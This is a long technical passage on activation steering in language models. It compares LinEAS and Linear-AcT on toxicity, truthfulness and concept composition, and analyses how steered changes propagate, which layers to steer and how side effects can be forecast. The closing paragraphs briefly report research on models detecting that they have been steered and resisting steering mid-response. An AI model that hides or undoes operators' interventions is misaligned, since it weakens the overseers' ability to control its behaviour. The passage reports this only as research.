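In the residual stream itself the gap does carry over. The LinEAS experiments included contrastive activation addition with a shift at one middle layer and with a shift at every layer, both at $\lambda = 1$. Each cell gives the toxicity rate on *RealToxicityPrompts* and then MMLU accuracy:

| Model | Unsteered | Middle layer, 32 sentences a side | Every layer, 32 a side | Every layer, 1,024 a side |
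|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00%, 60.95% | 2.86%, 60.47% | 1.15%, 37.67% | 0.90%, 53.35% |
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00%, 53.03% | 4.93%, 51.49% | 0.80%, 26.86% | 0.70%, 46.44% |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92%, 74.26% | 4.00%, 73.45% | 1.20%, 48.58% | 2.00%, 68.59% |

Shifting activations at one layer barely changes toxicity, but shifting them at every layer severely degrades the model. The usual method computes every vector on the unsteered model, so the overshoot in the example is a likely cause of the damage. It can't be the only cause, because more data would not reduce the overshoot, yet MMLU recovers considerably with 1,024 sentences. The vectors at all layers come from the same sentences, so random quirks of those sentences probably affect every layer and add up along the residual stream.

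Steering at many layers does not necessarily raise perplexity much. In the AcT ablation, applying separately fitted mean shifts at all 52 of Gemma2-2B's normalisation steps raised Wikipedia perplexity by only 0.13.

### When joint fitting gives a different answer

Joint estimation adjusts all the maps together to reduce one loss summed over the layers. In the two-layer example, it gives the same answer as sequential estimation with untouched targets, because shifts of 1 and 0 make both distances zero.

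The answers differ when the available maps can't match a layer exactly. Suppose only shifts are allowed and layer 2 replaces negative numbers with 0. At layer 1, the source values are 0 and 2, and the target values are −3 and 3. Sequential estimation first shifts the source by −1, to −1 and 1. Layer 2 turns these into 0 and 1, and the targets into 0 and 3. Shifting the source by 1 at layer 2 then gives 1 and 2. The mean squared distances are 4 at layer 1 and 1 at layer 2, for a total of 5.

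Joint estimation gives shifts of −0.6 and 0.8. The distances become 4.16 and 0.64, for a total of 4.80. The match at layer 1 is slightly worse, but the first shift leaves a better shape at layer 2. Sequential estimation can't make this trade-off because it fixes the first map without accounting for the second layer.

### How LinEAS trains its maps

LinEAS uses the same kind of map as Linear-AcT, with one scale and one shift for each coordinate. Before training, it runs the target sentences through the unmodified network once and stores their activations. Each training step then runs the source sentences through the network with all the current maps applied.

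At every site and for each coordinate, it sorts the steered source values across the sentences and compares them with the sorted target values. The loss adds up the one-dimensional squared Wasserstein distances over all $L$ sites and all $d_\ell$ coordinates at each:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{j=1}^{d_\ell} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\hat a_{\ell j}^{(i)} - b_{\ell j}^{(i)}\big)^2.$$

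(The sort command as printed in Rodríguez and colleagues' preprint would order the coordinates within each sentence. The distance makes sense only if the sort runs across sentences, one coordinate at a time.)

The derivative of the loss with respect to a steered value is proportional to the difference between that value and the target value of the same rank, so moving the value towards its target lowers the loss. Backpropagation carries these derivatives back through the frozen network to the scales and shifts of every earlier map.

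In the two-layer example with shifts $v_1$ and $v_2$, the loss is

$$(v_1 - 1)^2 + (2v_1 + v_2 - 2)^2.$$

At $v_1 = v_2 = 0$, the derivative with respect to $v_1$ is −10 (−2 from layer 1 and −8 from layer 2), and the derivative with respect to $v_2$ is −4. A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 gives $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = 0.4$. This moves the source mean at layer 2 to 2.4, slightly past the target mean, and further steps gradually return $v_2$ to 0.

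The toxicity experiments use a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and decays over 1,000 steps, and each step uses all 32 source and all 32 target sentences. Small batches make the sorted comparison coarse, and with a batch of one, there is nothing to sort. The published code's documentation recommends batches of at least four.

The method details and results below come from the preprint. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, *LinEAS*, Rodriguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) still claim an advantage on toxicity from a handful of unpaired examples. They no longer mention composing maps, and they claim automatic selection of neurons but no longer of layers, so I would treat the preprint's results on composing maps and selecting layers as more provisional.

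### The sparsity penalty

LinEAS can also penalise maps for departing from $w = 1$ and $c = 0$, the values that leave an activation unchanged. The full loss is $L_{\text{match}} + \gamma R$, with

$$R = \sum_\ell \rho_1\big(\|w_\ell - 1\|_1 + \|c_\ell\|_1\big) + \rho_G\sqrt{d_\ell}\,\big(\|w_\ell - 1\|_2 + \|c_\ell\|_2\big).$$

The $\rho_1$ term sums absolute values and tends to switch off single coordinates. The $\rho_G$ term treats a layer's scales as one group and its shifts as another, and can switch off a whole group. Together they form the sparse group lasso penalty.

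Ordinary gradient descent would make many parameters small without making them exactly zero. LinEAS therefore follows each gradient step with a proximal step. It first moves every entry of $w_\ell - 1$ and $c_\ell$ towards zero by a fixed threshold and sets any entry smaller than the threshold to zero. Then it shrinks each group as a whole:

$$z \leftarrow \max\!\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\tau}{\|z\|_2}\Big)\, z.$$

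For example, if the shifts are $(0.5, 0.02, -0.3)$, with a threshold of 0.05 for single entries and $\tau = 0.1$ for the group, the first operation gives $(0.45, 0, -0.25)$, whose length is about 0.51. The second multiplies this by 0.81 to give $(0.36, 0, -0.20)$. With $\tau = 0.6$, all three shifts would be zero. The preprint's printed algorithm omits the learning rate and the factor $\sqrt{d_\ell}$ from its thresholds, so it doesn't quite minimise the stated loss.

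A penalty of this kind can select between layers only if they are trained jointly. With $\gamma(|v_1| + |v_2|)$ added to the loss in the two-layer example, the best shifts for small $\gamma$ are $v_1 = 1 - \gamma/10$ and $v_2 = 0$, because the shift at layer 1 makes a second one unnecessary. If the shifts were fitted separately with the same penalty, they would be $1 - \gamma/2$ and $2 - \gamma/2$, so both layers would still be shifted.

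The penalty also weakens the maps that survive. A common remedy is to retrain the surviving parameters without the penalty, but Rodríguez and colleagues saw no improvement from retraining and left it out.

### Toxicity with 32 sentences a side

The main comparison sets the penalty to zero and takes the best site for each method. For LinEAS this is the normalisation steps, and for Linear-AcT the attention outputs. The preprint also tests both methods at both sites, and these toxicity rates on *RealToxicityPrompts* say more about joint training:

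| Model | Unsteered | Linear-AcT, normalisation | LinEAS, normalisation | Linear-AcT, attention | LinEAS, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00% | 2.75% | 1.07% | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00% | 1.35% | 0.73% | 1.60% | 2.10% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30% | 5.62% | 2.30% | 2.23% | 2.30% |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92% | 2.77% | 1.88% | 2.25% | 2.00% |

With each method at its best sites, LinEAS has the lower rate on three models and ties on DeepSeek-7B, where the difference between 2.30% and 2.23% is well within the variation between runs. Its lead on Qwen-1.5B is also within that variation. The lead is large only on Gemma2-2B, at 0.73% against 1.60%. LinEAS had twice as many parameters on that model, about 240,000 against 120,000, because each Gemma block has two normalisation steps after modules and only one attention output.

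The extra parameters don't explain the result on Gemma, since Linear-AcT reached only 1.35% when it steered the same normalisation steps. But at the attention outputs, joint training brings no consistent benefit. LinEAS is somewhat worse than Linear-AcT on Gemma, level with it on Qwen-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B, and slightly better on Qwen-7B. On Qwen-7B, however, LinEAS lowers MMLU from 74.26% to 71.34%, while Linear-AcT lowers it to 73.56%.

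The clearest advantage of LinEAS is that it still works at sites where Linear-AcT does badly. On DeepSeek-7B, Linear-AcT maps on the normalisation steps made the model more toxic than no steering, and inference-time intervention there raised the toxicity rate to 7.23%. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, this normalisation step comes just before the MLP and takes its input from the residual stream, which contains the effects of the earlier maps. If Linear-AcT fits each map to targets that the earlier maps have already moved, one would expect it to overshoot here.

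The researchers also used *Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity*, a set of 2,546 prompts that provoke toxic text more often. At their best sites, LinEAS and Linear-AcT reduced toxicity on Gemma2-2B from 13.39% to 4.02% and 7.76%, respectively. On the other three models, the two methods were within about 1.2 points of each other, and Linear-AcT did better on DeepSeek-7B.

LinEAS at its best site lowered MMLU by at most one point on any model. Wikipedia perplexity rose by 0.67 on Gemma2-2B and by less than 0.5 on the Qwen models, and fell slightly on DeepSeek-7B.

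As a stronger baseline, Rodríguez and colleagues trained a small adapter by reinforcement learning on the same 32 sentences, using the classifier that later scored the results as the reward. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, LinEAS matched the adapter on Qwen-1.5B, did slightly better on Gemma2-2B and fell behind on the two larger models. On the harder prompts, the adapter was ahead on all four models, by 12.09% to 5.07% on DeepSeek-7B. Its lead is partly to be expected, because it was trained on the classifier used for evaluation.

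### More data narrows the gap

With 1,024 source and 1,024 target sentences, the two kinds of fitting performed similarly. Toxicity on *RealToxicityPrompts* was 0.95% with LinEAS and 1.07% with Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, 0.90% and 0.95% on Qwen-1.5B, 1.52% and 1.65% on Qwen-7B, and 1.70% and 1.42% on DeepSeek-7B. On Gemma, inference-time intervention did better than both, at 0.30%. According to the preprint's caption, LinEAS wins on the harder prompts "by a large margin", but in the figures for those prompts Linear-AcT is slightly ahead on three of the four models.

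The TruthfulQA results show the same dependence on data more sharply. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model prefers the true answer:

| Model and map | Accuracy, 32 samples | MMLU, 32 samples | Accuracy, 1,024 samples | MMLU, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, unsteered | 30.23% | 60.95% | 30.23% | 60.95% |
| Linear-AcT | 27.22% | 32.10% | 32.90% | 60.17% |
| LinEAS | 32.26% | 60.34% | 31.77% | 60.41% |
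| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 21.18% | 53.03% | 21.18% | 53.03% |
| Linear-AcT | 24.94% | 27.59% | 25.65% | 51.40% |
| LinEAS | 24.21% | 52.08% | 23.82% | 52.37% |
| Qwen-7B, unsteered | 37.82% | 74.26% | 37.82% | 74.26% |
| Linear-AcT | 32.17% | 59.22% | 42.59% | 73.79% |
| LinEAS | 40.10% | 73.88% | 39.56% | 73.88% |

With 32 samples, Linear-AcT either lowers TruthfulQA accuracy or ruins the model's general knowledge. On Gemma2-2B, TruthfulQA alone would not reveal the damage, because accuracy is nearly as good as with 1,024 samples while MMLU is close to guessing. With 1,024 samples, Linear-AcT raises accuracy more than LinEAS on all three models, and LinEAS does not improve with the extra data.

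Joint training may not fully explain this. LinEAS and Linear-AcT also differ in how they fit their maps. Linear-AcT solves directly for the best line at each coordinate, while LinEAS improves its fit over a limited number of steps. Stopping early protects against fitting the noise in a small sample, and LinEAS maps get worse when training continues for 10,000 steps. Training each layer's map by gradient descent on only that layer's loss would test this explanation, but the preprint doesn't include that experiment.

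Joint fitting also takes more time and memory. With 32 source and 32 target sentences, fitting takes 4 seconds for inference-time intervention, 16 seconds for Linear-AcT, 564 seconds for LinEAS and 5,940 seconds for the reinforcement-learning adapter. Backpropagation has to keep the whole network's intermediate values in memory, which Linear-AcT doesn't need to do. For image generators, fitting can often be shortened. The notes to Rodriguez and colleagues' code report good results for most styles after 50 steps with a higher learning rate, instead of the 1,000 steps used in the paper.

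### Steering one coordinate in a hundred

Rodríguez and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.1 on Qwen-7B and counted how many coordinates the maps still changed. When the maps changed only about 1% of the coordinates at the steered sites (roughly 1,000 of 100,000), toxicity was the same as when they changed all of them, while Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU both improved. With 1,024 sentences, the same held at 1% to 5%. This worked with 1,000 training steps, but after only 100, strong sparsity left the maps too weak to have much effect.

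The result is useful to anyone who wants to disturb the model as little as possible, but it comes from one model. It also doesn't show that the selected coordinates work better than others. Comparing them with an equal number of random coordinates, as *Whispering Experts* did for its toxicity neurons, would help test that.

The evidence on layers is weaker. In maps for five concepts on Gemma2-2B, the group penalty repeatedly concentrated the changes at the same few positions, which the researchers take as a sign that some layers are crucial for inducing any concept. But those positions were around 14 to 16 with sparse maps and 5, 8 and 9 with dense ones, so a layer's importance evidently depends on how one penalises the maps.

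Sparse maps were also somewhat more interpretable. The researchers trained LinEAS on 94 everyday words and compared the resulting parameters for 83 pairs of these words. Words that people rate as similar tended to get similar maps, and a moderate penalty strengthened the correlation.

### Combining two concepts

If one set of maps makes a model write about fishing and another makes it write about elephants, the simplest way to get both is to apply one map after the other at every site. For affine maps this gives

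$$T_2(T_1(a)) = w_2 w_1\, a + w_2 c_1 + c_2,$$

so the order matters, because the second map rescales the shift of the first.

Rodríguez and colleagues fitted maps for day, night, elephant, football and fishing on Gemma2-2B, with 50 sentences for each concept and 50 sentences about generic situations as the shared source set. The model then wrote 200 continuations of "Once upon a time" for each pair of concepts, and Qwen-7B-Instruct judged which concepts appeared. These are average probabilities:

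| | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present, using its map alone | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| A given concept present, both maps on | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Both concepts present, both maps on | 0.013 | 0.19 |

Linear-AcT works better than LinEAS for single concepts but almost never works for pairs. The judge found both fishing and elephants in only two of Linear-AcT's 200 continuations for that pair, and those two were barely grammatical. LinEAS produced 25 continuations with both concepts, and most were readable.

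The formula may partly explain this. Linear-AcT maps that induce a concept tend to have $w$ below 1. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both 0.5, the second map halves the first concept's shift, and only a quarter of the original variation between inputs remains. The second map also receives activations that the first has already shifted, which are quite unlike the generic-sentence activations it was fitted to.

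Sparsity helped only slightly. LinEAS produced both concepts with probability 0.16 without any penalty and 0.19 with the group penalty. Both figures are far below the roughly 0.53 expected if each concept appeared independently with probability 0.73. Asking for both concepts in the prompt worked 17% of the time, so LinEAS did about as well here as a plain instruction.

### Images

The preprint compares the methods for image generation on DMD2, using five styles, such as watercolour and cyberpunk, and 32 prompts each for source and target. A CLIP-based score for how well the image matches the style was 0.30 for LinEAS and 0.29 for Linear-AcT, and the two methods' images were about equally similar to the unsteered ones.

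The difference was much larger when ten people judged the images. For 100 combinations of prompt and style, they chose the image that best blended the two while staying faithful to the original. They picked LinEAS 63% of the time, and either Linear-AcT or inference-time intervention the rest of the time.

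## How a steered activation affects the layers after it

Sequential and joint fitting both account for how earlier shifts affect later layers. A single vector added once to the residual stream illustrates what those layers do with a shift.

### One vector through the remaining blocks

Write $B_\ell$ for the total output of block $\ell$, so that $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + B_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$. Suppose someone adds $\lambda v$ after layer $k$, and let $\delta_\ell$ be the difference between the steered and unsteered streams after layer $\ell$. Then $\delta_k = \lambda v$, and at each later layer

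$$\delta_\ell = \delta_{\ell-1} + \big[B_\ell(h_{\ell-1} + \delta_{\ell-1}) - B_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big].$$

The skip connection passes the existing change on intact, and the bracket is the block's response to it. At the last layer, the total change is $\lambda v$ plus the responses of all the blocks in between. For a small change, the response is roughly the block's Jacobian $J_\ell$ times the change, which gives

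$$\delta_\ell \approx (\mathbf{I} + J_\ell)\,\delta_{\ell-1}.$$

Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the shift is $(1, 0)$, and every later block has the Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The change is $(0.8, 0.5)$ after one block and $(0.64, 0.9)$ after two. The two blocks have removed over a third of the original shift in the first coordinate, and most of the change is now in the second, which was not steered. In a real model, the Jacobian also depends on the activation, so the same steering vector leads to different changes for different inputs.

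### What normalisation does to the vector

The normalisation before each module makes every coordinate of its output depend on all the coordinates of its input. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same as dividing the vector by its length.

Dividing the activation $(3, 4)$ by its length, 5, gives $(0.60, 0.80)$. Adding $(12, 0)$ to the original activation gives $(15, 4)$, which has length 15.5 and normalizes to $(0.97, 0.26)$. Steering leaves the second coordinate at 4, but the value the next module receives for it falls from 0.80 to 0.26, about a third of what it was. If that coordinate carried the topic of the conversation, the module would have much less information about it.

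The same shift changes a longer activation less after normalisation. Adding $(12, 0)$ to $(30, 40)$ lowers the second coordinate's normalised value only from 0.80 to 0.69. In Qwen2.5-7B, Dang and Ngo found that activation lengths grow quickly in the early layers, level off in the middle and grow sharply again near the output. The effect of a fixed steering strength therefore varies by layer. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which studies how traits pass from one model to the next, corrects for this by scaling the strength to the average activation length at each layer.

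Normalisation fixes the length of each module's input however large $\lambda$ becomes, so the modules' responses stay bounded while $\lambda v$ keeps growing. When $\lambda$ is large enough, little except the direction of $v$ remains after the final normalisation, and the model assigns nearly the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the limit for transformers and also analyses a simplified model in which the steered activation feeds directly into the output scores. As $\lambda$ rises in that model, most words related to the target concept become more likely, then less likely as probability shifts to the few words most strongly tied to it. Unrelated words peak at lower strengths. At intermediate strengths, the concept is prominent and the vocabulary is still varied. The paper's tests on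 eleven language models supported these predictions.

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) saw a similar effect in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, when steering several layers turned Llama-3-8B's text into nonsense. The length of the final activation hardly changed, but the steering direction dominated the normalised vector. These failures may not be typical, because 97% of them came from one trait, the desire to create allies.

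### How later tokens pick up the change

Attention carries the change to other tokens. A head computes a query for the current token and compares it with a key for each token so far, which gives the attention weights. It then uses these weights to average the tokens' values. Suppose a method adds $\lambda v$ to every token. If the attention weights $A_{ij}$ and the normalisation scales $r_j$ stayed fixed, the head's output at token $i$ would change by

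$$\Big(\lambda \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{r_j}\Big)\, W_{OV}(\gamma \odot v),$$

where $\gamma$ holds the normalisation's learned scales and $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The text affects only the number in brackets. The vector after it is the same for every prompt, so each head responds partly by adding a constant vector of its own. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) calls this the steering value vector. For refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B, some heads' steering value vectors pointed to the same words whichever method had produced the steering vector.

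The shift also changes the queries and keys, and therefore which tokens the head attends to. This effect does depend on the prompt.

During generation, the model stores each token's keys and values, so later tokens still attend to the altered ones after steering stops. It is unclear how long this sustains the behaviour. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a similar response one step after an edit, but it measures activations over a four-token window that still includes the edited token. It recommends repeating the intervention at every step.

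### Why depth matters

The early layers may not yet represent whether the concept applies. In Dang and Ngo's experiment, activations for the two sets of prompts overlapped near zero along the steering direction in the early layers, separated clearly in the middle layers and moved somewhat closer together towards the end. A shift in the middle layers acts on a concept that the model already represents, and many later blocks can still respond to it. A shift after the last block acts only through the final normalisation and the output scores, so it mainly favours particular words.

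Heyman and Vandeputte point to another constraint on early steering. A prompt influences every layer, because each layer can attend to the prompt's tokens. A shift at one layer can reproduce the effect the prompt has accumulated by that point, but it can match the prompt fully only if the prompt would have added nothing more at later layers.

Billa measured how strongly the rest of the network amplifies a small random change, 1% of the activation's length. In Gemma-2-2B, steering had the least effect at the layers where amplification was greatest, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.99 for the five task families. Billa takes high amplification as a sign that steering will be unpredictable. But depth could explain much of the correlation, because the steering effect also increases towards the later layers.

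### How far the best layers agree

| Task | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense (Qwen2.5-7B) and translation (Llama-3.1-8B) | 7 of 28; 8 of 32 | 25% |
| Multiple-choice behaviours (Llama 2 7B and 13B) | 13 of 32; 14–15 of 40 | 35–41% |
| 67 behaviours (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B) | 16 of 34; 22 of 48; 13 of 28 | 46–47% |
| Facts, arithmetic and word tasks (four models) | 23–25 of 26; 25–31 of 32; 25–26 of 28 | 78–97% |
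| Owls (a 28-layer model) | 26 of 28 | 93% |

The table covers quite different tasks. Broad behaviours usually respond best to steering around the middle layers, while Billa's single-word answers need late layers. For the single-word tasks, the table lists the layer where the logit lens is most accurate. On Gemma-2-2B, steering at that layer worked as well or nearly as well as steering at the best layer for four of the five task families. On number and word sequences, steering at layer 24 had a clear effect with little disturbance to unrelated prompts, while steering at layer 13 did not.

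The close agreement on the 67 behaviours is partly a result of how the experiment was set up. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used one layer per model for all 67, and on two of the models they searched only among middle layers. The vectors for past tense and translation came from much later layers than the ones they were added to, so they don't provide a direct comparison either.

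The concepts that respond to steering are more consistent across models. The logit-lens accuracy that Billa measured on Gemma-2-2B predicted the size of the steering effect for the same concepts on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. Someone could therefore use a small model to rule out unpromising concepts, but would still have to choose a layer for the larger model.

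### Choosing layers from the activations

A grid search over layers measures the outcome of steering directly but requires many runs of the steered model, so researchers have looked for ways to choose a layer using only the source and target activations. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, ranks layers by how accurately a classifier separates the two sets of activations.

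In Selective Steering, Dang and Ngo project the two means onto one direction $d$ shared by all layers, and steer only where

$$(d^\top \bar a)(d^\top \bar b) < 0,$$

which means that the two means lie on opposite sides of zero. This is not quite a test of separation. Means at −0.1 and 0.1 pass even if the sets overlap almost completely, while means at 1 and 9 fail even if the sets do not overlap at all. The rule works only if zero happens to lie between the groups wherever the concept is present. Measuring positions from the midpoint of the two means wouldn't help, because every layer at which the means differ would then pass.

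LayerNavigator (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) scores each layer by how well its activations separate the sets and how consistently the differences within pairs point the same way. It then steers the highest-scoring layers. Scoring reuses the activations collected for the steering vectors, so it adds little computation.

LayerNavigator's advantage over choosing layers at random can be very small. *TopoSteer* (2026) compares both methods with its own layer selector, which uses topology (the study of shape and connectedness), on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. With two layers steered, the average score over six tasks was 83.9 for TopoSteer's selector, 83.1 for LayerNavigator and 83.0 for random layers. With three layers, the scores were 83.7, 81.7 and 82.4 respectively. These results come from one large model, and LayerNavigator's low average with three layers comes mostly from a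 single task.

### A different layer for each input

The best layer can also vary between inputs. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) added difference-of-means vectors at every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, using multiple-choice questions from 13 datasets. A question's best layer was on average 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Using the best layer for each question raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These gains are upper limits, because finding the best layer for a question requires knowing which answer shows the behaviour.

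For new questions, a small network predicts the layer from a vector representing the prompt. Training it takes less than a minute after the layer sweep, which is also needed to choose a fixed layer. The predicted layers consistently worked better than a fixed one.

Nelwan and Wicaksono extended the idea to several layers, using yes-or-no questions about six traits. The table shows the average gain in the probability of the desired answer across the six traits when three layers are steered. It excludes questions where the unsteered model already gave that answer a probability of at least 99%.

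| How the layers are chosen | Llama-3-8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all inputs, by LayerNavigator | 20.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Same for all inputs, by average effect on the test questions | 24.1 points | 14.6 points |
| Predicted for each input | 30.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Best for each input, using the answers | 32.5 points | 21.7 points |

On Llama, the predictor achieves most of the possible gain. On Aya, it does much better than LayerNavigator but barely better than the fixed layers with the largest average effect, although choosing those layers required the answers to the test questions.

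Some of the benefit of choosing layers for each question may come from correcting a fault in the vectors. On Llama, when steering at fixed layers lowered the probability of the desired answer on questions where that answer was "No", it raised the probability by 10 to 19 points on questions where the answer was "Yes". Nelwan and Wicaksono infer that the vectors still push the model towards a literal word as well as towards the trait. A predictor can compensate by picking, for each question, layers where the vector pushes towards the right word. Better-balanced training examples might give some of the same gain with fixed layers.

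Their results also show that nearby layers add little to one another. The useful layers lay in a narrow band around the middle, where the steering vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. In 15 of 24 comparisons, taking the three layers with the largest individual effects was statistically as good as searching every set of three. In 61% of the Aya cases that still had room for improvement, the set found by exhaustive search included one of the first three layers, where steering did almost nothing, so it effectively steered only two layers.

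### Forecasting side effects

Each block's response spreads a shift to other directions, so steering one behaviour often changes others. Ong and colleagues measured this for 67 behaviours, including refusal, empathy and giving examples. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour, steered at several strengths on 96 prompts, and had a judge model score every response from 1 to 4 for all 67 behaviours. The effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is the average slope of $j$'s score against steering strength. This took about 128,000 responses per model.

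Between 33% and 50% of the tested effects were statistically significant, so each steered behaviour had about 22 to 33 side effects. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths. A trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. For instance, steering towards more initiative also tended to produce longer explanations.

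The effects are often asymmetric. Among the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity between two steering vectors can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. The best measure of similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in the effects.

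Ong and colleagues' forecast follows the shift through the network. From 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary responses per model, they fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the activation four or five layers later from the activation at the steered layer. They also train a linear probe $r_j$ at the later layer to recognise each behaviour. The predicted effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j^\top W v_i.$$

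In two dimensions, let $v_1 = r_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = r_2 = (0, 1)$, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Steering the first behaviour then changes the second by −0.5, while steering the second changes the first by +0.5. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, from which one would expect neither behaviour to affect the other.

To test the forecast, they predicted all the side effects of a new steering vector and compared their ranking with the measured one. These are the average rank correlations:

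| Prediction method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Map and probe | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe on the true activation change | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Reliability of the measurements | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The map helps on all three models, but its forecasts are still far less accurate than the reliability of the measurements would allow. Among the 10% of effects with the largest predicted size, the forecast gave the right direction 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecast was worse at predicting size. Some behaviours react strongly to almost any steering, and a behaviour's average reaction to other vectors identified the largest effects better than the forecast did.

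Replacing the map with the true activation change improves the correlation only on Gemma-3-12B, so most of the remaining error comes from the probes. These comparisons already exclude behaviours that the probes could not recognise reliably, leaving 37 to 46 of the 67. A judge model produced all the scores. One researcher rated examples of 15 important behaviours by hand, and these ratings reached the required agreement with the judge on only four.

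Another weakness is that the map is fitted to how activations vary in ordinary text, not to interventions. Suppose two coordinates always rise and fall together, but only the first affects the later layer. Ridge regression, which Ong and colleagues use, would attribute half the effect to each coordinate, so it would predict that steering the second alone changes the later layer, when it doesn't. This matters less when steering vectors follow the same patterns as ordinary activations, but large vectors often don't.

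### Changing the computation or only the answer

A model might use a changed activation in its later reasoning, or the change might only make a particular answer more likely. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 4, and someone changes it internally to 7. A model that uses the edited total will answer 9 if the next instruction is "add 2" and 14 if it is "double it". A vector that only makes the answer 9 more likely will do so in both cases.

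To run this test, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the activation at the token for the current bit to represent the opposite value, without changing the written token, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the edited state.

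It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for equally complex edits in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the answer usually changed to match, so the edit had altered a value that the model went on to use.

On the first version of the task, steering with a function vector (the average output of a few selected attention heads) produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the direct edit's success rate. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that the direct edit used. The two methods therefore changed the activation in quite different ways, although later layers may have converted the function vector into the same internal state.

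For ordinary language tasks, Shih and colleagues tested whether later layers turn the vector into changes that persist without it. They added the vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, so that only the responses of the blocks in between remained. Across 14 vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, early subtraction always removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when they subtracted the vector at blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. For most of the network, then, the effect depended on the skip connection still carrying the original vector.

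Another experiment changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the new assignment 93% of the time and Llama 70%. The steering effect did not change with the assignment in either model, so the vectors were not promoting a general notion of the correct answer.

The vector's direction mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, vectors of the same length pointing in other directions had little or no positive effect. In Qwen, the function vector for a different task worked slightly better than the intended one, and a random direction had about a third of the intended vector's effect.

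These tests cover a narrow set of cases. The researchers trained the first model to write its state explicitly, and the language tests changed only the last token of each prompt. A model could still hold the relevant state across several tokens or layers.

### Do later layers undo the change?

Later layers sometimes compensate when part of a model is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer at a time and found that another attention layer often compensated for part of the effect. Some late MLPs also lower the score of the highest-scoring token, which could weaken the effect of a vector that promotes one particular word.

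Normalisation is a simpler form of compensation. If removing a component makes the activation shorter, dividing by the new length enlarges everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolates this mechanism by removing an attention head from the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation could compensate. The normalisation restored part of the head's lost effect.

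These experiments removed components, so they don't show how much of an added vector later blocks cancel. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, an edit at layer 16 was still visible at layer 31, and the strength that best matched the reference data stayed in a similar range across the layers in between. If later blocks had cancelled much of the edit while preserving the natural difference between texts, matching the reference data at layer 31 should have required a stronger edit.

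Later layers may also convert different steering vectors into a common signal. *Steering Awareness* (2025) examines how a model detects that someone has steered it. For 18 concepts, the changes in activation turned steadily towards the same "detection" direction from layer 28 to layer 41. Disabling the five most important attention heads at any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%, so no small group of heads was essential.

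A model can also recover partway through a response while the vector is still being added. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic using directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features. In 3.8% of Llama-3.3-70B's responses, the model interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. Smaller models did this less often. Switching off 26 features associated with staying on topic reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, which suggests that those features contribute to the recovery but do not fully explain it.

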